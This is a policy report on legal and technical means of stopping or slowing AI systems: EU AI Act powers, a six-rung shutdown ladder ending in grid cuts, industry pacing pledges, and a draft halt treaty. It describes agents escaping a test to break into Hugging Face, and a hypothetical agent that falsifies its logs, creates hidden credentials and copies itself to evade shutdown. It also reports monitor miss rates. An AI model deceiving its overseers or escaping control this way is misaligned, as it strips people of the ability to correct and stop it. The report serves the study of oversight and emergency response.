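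The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of a year's revenue is about eleven days' worth, and fewer for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. As with H.R. 9917, a developer could decide to pay, but it would risk its position in a market of about 450 million people. It could also ask the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, but the decision would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

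Withdrawing the model from the EU market would not switch it off. The developer could keep serving Americans from the same servers, because it can sort customers by country much more easily than by nationality. The British government's objection applies here too, since the EU can protect Europeans from using or depending on a dangerous model, but not from an agent that someone runs abroad.

### Does the AI Act cover internal tests?

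The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their escaped agents as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models. It also reported that some lawyers think the Act does not cover internal tests.

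Their argument rests on an exemption in Article 2 for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test, and one of the two models involved was never meant for release. The exemption is sensible because a developer that had to satisfy every rule before its first experiment could hardly find out whether a model was safe.

The Commission has at least three replies. First, the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the break-in involved Hugging Face's actual servers. OpenAI can answer that the Act uses this phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, while its agents got out by accident. Second, the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale on July 9, two days before the break-in, so if the launch included Europe, the testing no longer came before release. Third, Article 55 requires developers of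 the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from "development" as well as from sale and use. It would be strange to impose that duty and then exempt everything that happens during development.

The lawyers' case is stronger for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol. But even if the Commission wins on both, its power to withdraw models from the market wouldn't apply to the unreleased one. The Commission would have to request better containment instead, and it would still be up to OpenAI to end a test that went wrong.

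The table compares the three powers.

| | Who decides | On what trigger | Who carries it out | Who can appeal | Does the power exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (Lords amendment) | A secretary of state | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise an important network, with a risk of catastrophe | The data center operator or AI provider; officials may step in directly if it breaks the rules | The operator or provider, in the High Court | No, and the government opposed it in September 2026 |
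| California (November recommendations) | The state; legislation would have to name the official | An emergency in which the developer refuses to contain its system | The developer | Legislation would have to settle this | No; legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026 |
| European Union (AI Act) | The European Commission | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" under the rules for general-purpose models | The developer, by restricting or withdrawing the model in the EU | The developer, in the EU's General Court | Yes, since August 2, 2026 |

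## Cutting a data center's electricity

Most of the powers that lawmakers have proposed involve ordering a company to stop its own machines. Cutting off a data center's electricity would not require the company's consent. In October 2026, Colgan and colleagues, a group led from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law.

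The white paper covers only U.S. sites where companies run models, not those where they train them. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the buildings that could house a dangerous agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it. The paper also leaves out human misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in both cases officials can find an owner and order them to act.

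### Six rungs

The paper treats a power cut as the last in a series of escalating responses because it is the least precise and most expensive.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the system or cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
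| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, the exchanges where networks meet, the data center's landlord | Officials must reach many private companies, one missed route is enough to fail, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
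| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents in tests may be able to get past the first rung. Agents have also used credentials their operators did not know about, which defeats the second. Monitoring is far from reliable. Axios reports on ten trials of Anthropic's monitors against 40 simulated attacks, which were designed for a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Twenty of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

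### An agent with false logs

The paper illustrates the ladder with an invented case. A developer licenses the weights of a frontier model to a mid-sized firm. The firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center, a building that many companies share. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees.

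The firm has authority over the agent and should be able to stop it in minutes, but doesn't know that it needs to. The agent sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. If a hospital called to complain, the firm's staff could check the logs and reply in good faith that their agent had done nothing.

The developer probably understands the underlying model best, but it can't control this copy. Its license governs what the firm may build and sell, and doesn't let the developer operate the agent or the machines. Even if the developer could cancel the license, the agent would keep running.

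Each victim has only part of the information. A hospital can see the break-in on its own network, but it has no authority over the agent and can only try to block it, as Hugging Face did in July. Blocking it is hard because the agent has created more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them.

The data center operator has practical control over the building and can cut its power from the inside, but it sees only a tenant that pays its bills. If it switches off the tenant's machines because of a stranger's accusation over the phone, and the accusation is wrong, it may have to pay damages. The utility knows even less, because it sees only that the building is drawing roughly its usual amount of electricity.

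The agent can keep running even if everyone who believes it is dangerous is willing to stop it. The firm has the authority to shut it down, but it is the victims who have the evidence. The data center operator can cut the power but has no good way to judge which of them is right. Convincing the firm might be the quickest remedy, since it could then end its own program unless the agent had also taken over the controls.

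A power cut would help only in a fairly narrow range of cases. The agent has to be capable enough, or its owners ignorant enough, for the first five rungs to fail, yet it must be unable to move to other hardware. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They have in mind a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They don't rest their argument on a civilizational emergency, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in one.

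*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Cutting the power is a response to the first kind. For the second, the paper recommends investing in resilience immediately, to limit what an AI system could attack.

### Failing to agree in time

The white paper gives four ways in which the upper rungs could fail:

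- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. Anthropic at first declined to withdraw Fable, though it considered the danger minor.
- The developer is unable to act, because the system is operating on its own.
- The agent has turned the system's credentials and monitoring against the people who rely on them.
- Nobody can agree quickly enough that the system has escaped control.

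Colgan and colleagues argue against treating these four failures as independent. A capable AI system could cause all four by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, and an adversarial system would try to do so. The failures could therefore occur together more often than once in 10,000 incidents, the rate expected if each had an independent 10 percent chance of happening.

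But the fourth failure can happen without an adversary, as it did when OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue on June 27. In the RAND Corporation report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and there was no consensus on the best warning signs. In the invented case, a hospital, the firm and a federal agency could look at the same evidence and each reasonably conclude that somebody else should act first.

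OpenAI has since tried to solve this problem inside the company by no longer requiring staff to agree that a danger is real before pausing an agent's activity. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. According to Axios, responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

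Such a rule works well on the lower-numbered rungs, where a mistake does little harm. Pausing one internal test for an afternoon would barely disrupt OpenAI's work. But a utility that cut power to a shared data center whenever nobody could rule out a danger within half an hour would repeatedly disconnect businesses that had nothing to do with the agent. The threshold therefore has to rise with each rung, and people need more time to agree that it has been crossed.

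### A building that runs without the grid

Before anyone can cut the power, officials have to know which building to disconnect. In the hypothetical case, the victims see an intruder on their networks, and the firm that rents the machines doesn't know that the intruder is its own agent. Hugging Face took a week to learn whose agents had attacked it, and officials would also have to learn which building the company was running them in.

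Even when the address is known, disconnecting a data center from the grid is a poor way to shut it down, because batteries and generators may keep the machines running. Data centers have this equipment so that a grid failure doesn't interrupt their customers' service. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after their grid connection had been severed.

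The US government already relies on data centers' backup generators. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the Energy Department told East Coast data centers in July to run on their generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning. Officials can therefore get data centers off the grid at short notice, at least when the operators cooperate, but in this case the data centers were supposed to keep working on generator power.

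Backup power can fail. Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reports that AI's rapid swings in demand are making batteries, generators and cooling systems wear out or malfunction. But officials can't depend on these failures to shut a system down. Generators also run out of fuel eventually, but an agent may be able to copy itself elsewhere long before then.

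Some new data centers won't have a grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt, gas-powered, off-grid site in West Texas. Microsoft is developing one of about two gigawatts with the oil company Chevron, 30 miles away. To cut the power at these sites, officials would have to give the order to the power plant's operator or perhaps to the company that supplies its gas. The plant's operator may be the same company whose AI they want to stop.

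They might also disagree among themselves. One xAI data center runs on its own gas turbines, and in June 2026 the Justice Department sided with xAI in a lawsuit over them. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security and revealed that the military had used xAI's model Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. If a dangerous agent were running there, the Defense Department might object to cutting the power.

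### Who could order the disconnection

The utility can physically disconnect a building, and the grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, has to deal with the consequences. 404 Media reports that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when a data center disconnected from PJM, the grid that connects 13 states. A grid operator asked to drop a large data center without warning would have good reason to want time to prepare, even if it accepted that the agent was dangerous.

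Neither company has a procedure for this. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency, or for the possibility that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. If a federal official phoned and asked, the utility would have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer without clear legal protection.

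Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act looks like the most promising federal power for cutting a data center's electricity, but it does not mention cutting off a customer. Congress wrote it in 1935 to keep electricity flowing. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes it as giving the energy secretary certain authorities over the temporary operation of the electricity system during emergencies. The secretary can order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of power. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, discusses a typical recent use. In May 2025, the Energy Department ordered Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, to halt the planned retirement of its J.H. Campbell power plant.

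The department's rules, as reproduced by PJM (2024), apply section 202(c) to any "entity" that owns or operates facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing electricity. An order would therefore normally go to the utility, not the data center. It is less clear whether Amazon would count as such an entity for having built its own power plant, because the definition describes a private or public corporation as a "utility".

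A determined administration might try section 202(c) anyway. It could argue that the power to direct the delivery of electricity includes the power to order that none be delivered, much as Lutnick argued in June that answering a foreigner's question was an export. *The President and the Power Grid* describes a wider shift in control of the grid from expert agencies to the president, which makes such an attempt easy to imagine. It might succeed long enough to matter. But a utility's lawyers could reasonably advise it to wait for a court ruling, and Colgan and colleagues worry about that delay.

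They think that if private firms won't act voluntarily, a court order is the realistic way to get a shutdown. This is partly because a court order can overcome a data center operator's refusal, on the fourth rung of the ladder. The operator controls the backup generators as well as the connection to the grid, and can switch off one tenant's machines while leaving everyone else's running. An order to the utility can't stop the generators or cut power to only one tenant.

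Courts are slow compared with an AI agent, but American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if the harm is immediate. How quickly a judge would act depends on the evidence. In the hypothetical case, the firm would produce logs showing that its agent was innocent, while the hospitals would have records of an intruder they could not identify. A judge might want an expert to examine the machines, and the operator would have to permit this. Heatmap News notes that the agent might copy itself elsewhere before the court process was finished.

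If a judge grants the order, it is at least clear who is responsible. The operator can obey without guessing whether the accusation is true, and the tenant can challenge the decision afterwards. These advantages are hard to get when the request comes by phone at midnight, however urgent it is.

### Do the proposals neglect the "how"?

Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Klaassen and Frazier made nearly the opposite complaint, that lawmakers leave it dangerously unclear who activates the switch.

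The *AI Kill Switch Act* partly supports the white paper. It names the official who would give the order and requires companies to be able to obey it. That is probably enough for a model running on its developer's own servers.

The bill would work badly for the agent with false logs. By hiding its actions from the firm's monitoring, the agent probably caused a "covered incident". The developer is presumably large enough to fall under the bill, but it doesn't control this copy. The firm does, but it is mid-sized and probably falls below the bill's revenue threshold. The homeland security secretary could therefore give the developer an order it couldn't carry out, and might have no power to give the firm one.

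The British amendment is outside the paper's American scope, but it addresses the criticism better because it would require data center operators to prepare in advance to obey an order.

Outside legislatures, many people are working on how to shut an AI system down but saying little about who has the authority to order it. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Axios also describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account, and block the credentials the agent needs. It would not block credentials that the operator doesn't know exist, which is the problem on the second rung.

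Rosenfeld (2026) goes furthest in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, proposing mechanical circuit breakers, with no connection to the internet, that would trip automatically in an emergency and cut power to the internet and therefore to AI. He wants to avoid leaving the choice to governments or companies. But somebody would still have to decide in advance what trips the breakers. A false alarm could take down the internet, and the decision would be much harder to correct once the breakers had tripped.

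The white paper's criticism is therefore right about cutting electricity and about agents that run beyond their developer's control, but it is too broad as a description of all work on stopping AI systems.

### Who would bring these people together

Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare by writing clear escalation procedures and rehearsing them. They want governments to consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who raise an alarm, agree with developers on what counts as a loss of control, and track computing resources. Tracking these resources could make it easier to find the right building.

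The recommendation assigns coordination across industries and countries jointly to developers, the government institutes that test AI, and "relevant government departments", without putting any of them in charge. These are sensible participants for a meeting, but in an emergency the hospital with the evidence needs one telephone number to call, and whoever answers needs to know how to reach the data center operator.

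*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the National Security Council's principals committee, the senior officials who advise the president, and had to recommend a US response to an AI crisis. According to RAND's full report, the AI in the scenario controls robots, drones and the control systems for critical infrastructure such as water and power. A utility, which has no seat on the committee, could then no longer rely on its own computers to cut off a data center and might have to send an employee to open a switch by hand.

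## AI companies trying to slow down together

If developers held dangerous systems back, officials would not have to find the right building to shut one down. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said the industry should slow down, but their companies kept releasing more capable models. A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to rivals, one of which may build a dangerous system anyway.

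Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. That may be right, but some of the companies' statements better fit a very similar problem that is much easier to solve.

### Racing and stopping in numbers

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must either stop or race. The numbers below are only an illustration. They show how good each outcome is for A and then for B, counting profit, safety and anything else the company cares about. In this version, racing pays whatever the other company does:

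| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B stops, company A gets a payoff of 3 by stopping and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race. Each then gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because a company that is far ahead still fears losing control of its own model:

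| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better by racing if B races, but now it does better by stopping if B stops. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company would stop if it were assured that the other would too.

A promise can provide that assurance if the other company believes it. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to stop. If stopping alone could ruin A, and so was worth −3 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 80 percent sure. Inspectors who can see what B is training might make A that confident, even without the threat of a fine.

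In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise is worth little because each company gains by breaking it, even if it trusts the other. Inspectors can report cheating, but someone also has to make it unprofitable. The penalty has to be more than 2, which is what a company gains by racing while the other stops. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the penalty has to be more than 4.

Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without an outside enforcer, because each can punish cheating by racing from then on. With the numbers in the first table, that threat is enough to deter cheating if each round has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. It fails if one round could settle the race, for instance because the winner's AI builds better AI too quickly for anyone else to catch up.

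Both problems get harder as the number of companies grows. If five companies are each 80 percent likely to stop, independently of one another, the chance that any given company's four rivals will all stop is only 41 percent. The companies may also disagree about the danger. One that thinks the risk is small will race whatever the others do, and a rival that would have stopped with it then does better by racing too.

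### Promises before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared compatible values, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

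OpenAI alone judged whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and to keep the promise it would have had to admit that it was losing. OpenAI appears never to have invoked the promise.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Most of the leading American developers did publish frameworks, but several signatories missed the deadline. The companies set their own thresholds, and nobody could penalize them for breaking the promise. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI's caution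 therefore depends partly on what its rivals do, as in an assurance game.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed a more detailed plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. The developers would resume only after analyzing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

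Alaga and Schuett described four ways to hold developers to a coordinated pause: public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a single auditor for all of them, or a law. Public pressure and an agreement without penalties might be enough if each developer prefers to pause as long as the others do (an assurance game). If each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, a coordinated pause probably needs a law, or at least an agreement with substantial penalties.

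No group of developers has adopted the plan. Developers test for dangerous capabilities, but they have paused one at a time, usually after an incident of their own. Sam Altman said the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's rivals had no obligation to pause with it.

### September 2026: an essay and its supporters

In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers backed a statement about slowing down. It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support an international effort. Leo Gao, one of the signatories at OpenAI, compared what might be coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The company heads followed in the fall:

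| Date | What they promised | To whom | What happens if they break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Anthropic will give outside evaluators permanent access | The public | The evaluators can publish what they find |
| September 12 | Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis support slowing down, without naming a model they would delay | The public | Nothing |
| September 29 | Under an accord with the White House, companies will form safety teams and hire outside auditors | The US government | No set penalty, as the commitments are voluntary |
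| November 30 | Anthropic will delay training its next model and hold back general releases | The public | Anthropic can change its plans, though its evaluators might object |
| November 30 | OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and wants agreed limits | The public and other developers | OpenAI named no consequence |

In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had shown at Hugging Face how a group of them could go wrong. He worried that such a group could take over the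 entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, not that they should halt training. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps: placing evaluators inside every frontier company, setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

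Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators access. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, they have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic cannot edit what they publish. This is a useful first step in an assurance game, because it lets rivals check whether Anthropic is keeping its word. But it doesn't limit how fast any company develops AI, and rivals gain little confidence from it until they give evaluators similar access. Ten days earlier, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had asked for more, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

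Critics also asked why anyone should let Anthropic set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when it proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown would keep Anthropic ahead if it limited how fast companies may improve their models. If it instead limited how capable any model may be, Anthropic would have to stop first and the others could catch up.

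### Does competition law forbid an agreement?

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the company heads made an illegal deal, mostly on September 12, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their complaint that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability."

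The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the subscribers first have to show that there was an agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. That looks like a weak point, since rivals can endorse the same idea without agreeing to do anything.

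An actual agreement would carry more legal risk. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a contract not to release anything more capable than their current models before July. Their customers would get less than competition would have given them, and the companies might not be able to defend the contract on safety grounds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a similar defense from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The court ruled against the association because its defense rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful.

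Much of what the companies might do together, however, is probably legal already. They can share incident reports and develop common tests while each decides for itself how fast to go. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a competition lawyer, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Altman agreed that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before starting on safety work.

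Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

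Suspicion of these agreements is reasonable, since companies have often given respectable reasons for agreeing not to compete. It is a better argument against letting the companies write the limits than against having limits at all. Regulators could promise not to sue, but that might not help much, because subscribers still could. Only Congress could reliably protect a private agreement from those lawsuits.

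Competition law probably allows the cooperation that would help in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. Such cooperation includes inspections and shared information. The law makes it risky for companies to agree on a binding limit with penalties, which they would need if each does better by racing whatever the others do. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

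### The White House Accord

President Trump at first dismissed the calls to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On September 29, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

On December 3 the White House announced deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

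These measures could make a slowdown easier to verify, but a company could meet both deadlines and still train its next model as fast as before. The accord covers more of the leading American developers than a single company's promise could, and breaking even a voluntary promise to this White House may be risky. In June, OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after Anthropic had refused one and received an order.

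### November 30: Anthropic slows down alone

Anthropic went further at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The delay, which no incident had prompted, would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use it mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

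Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

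The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Six weeks presumably shrink to a few days because the researchers keep finding better methods, so the delayed training run produces a better model than it would have in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The two judgments are compatible because a six-week delay can erase a good part of a company's lead and still make almost no difference to when someone builds a dangerous system. The estimate also leaves out the better security that Anthropic mainly wanted from the delay.

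By the same group's modeling, waiting periods would do more:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60-to-90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians and are very uncertain. The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible.

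Amodei has an argument for acting alone anyway, which he calls the "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. In terms of the tables, rewards from recruits and customers raise the value of being careful even when others are not. These rewards could plausibly persuade a rival to adopt a practice that requires little effort, such as publishing a risk report, but they seem less likely to persuade it to give up six weeks.

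Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster by staying at the frontier to set an example. He also thinks the standard it sets is still far too low.

### OpenAI's proposal and the problem of measurement

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. A company that means this is in an assurance game, because winning the race alone would not be worth the risk.

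Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI said that in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". So it has been willing to stop alone for a short time, at least right after an incident like this.

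Companies can't respect a limit unless they can measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A model that gives every word that actually comes next a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Pachocki had also published OpenAI's scores.

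Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A developer could use it to make a model much better at hacking while leaving the model's predictions unchanged, and so stay within the limit.

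This is a serious objection to using perplexity alone, but less serious if the companies combine it with other tests. Two competitors have now at least published figures for the same measure.

The obvious alternative is to limit computing power, but Kaplan's post shows a problem with limiting the size of training runs. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated, and better methods accounted for most of the recent progress. The AI Futures Project would instead cap the total computing power that companies use for AI research. This would also slow the search for better methods, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. To enforce the cap, inspectors would have to distinguish research from running models for customers, which can happen on the same machines.

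## A treaty to halt AI, and models that anyone can download

The last step of Amodei's plan was an agreement with authoritarian governments, since neither a promise among American companies nor an act of Congress would bind developers in China. In November 2025, four researchers drafted such an agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit whose founder and president co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues for a treaty on the grounds that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe."

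*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. This would be a pause rather than a shutdown, because people could keep using existing models.

### What the treaty would stop

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

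| Operations used | What the treaty would require |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The country reports the code and data in advance, and an American and a Chinese inspector both approve the training in writing |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs much smaller than those developers already do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. They would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

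A limit on computing power isn't enough if researchers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. So the treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips.

Scher and colleagues do not specify when the halt would end. They suggest, as one possible condition, that alignment researchers first build a years-long record of success.

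### Finding the chips

Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are much easier to track than software. Within 120 days, each member country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and house it in a declared facility. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find the smaller ones, they would rely on sales records, police investigations and whistleblowers, to whom other treaty members would offer asylum. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

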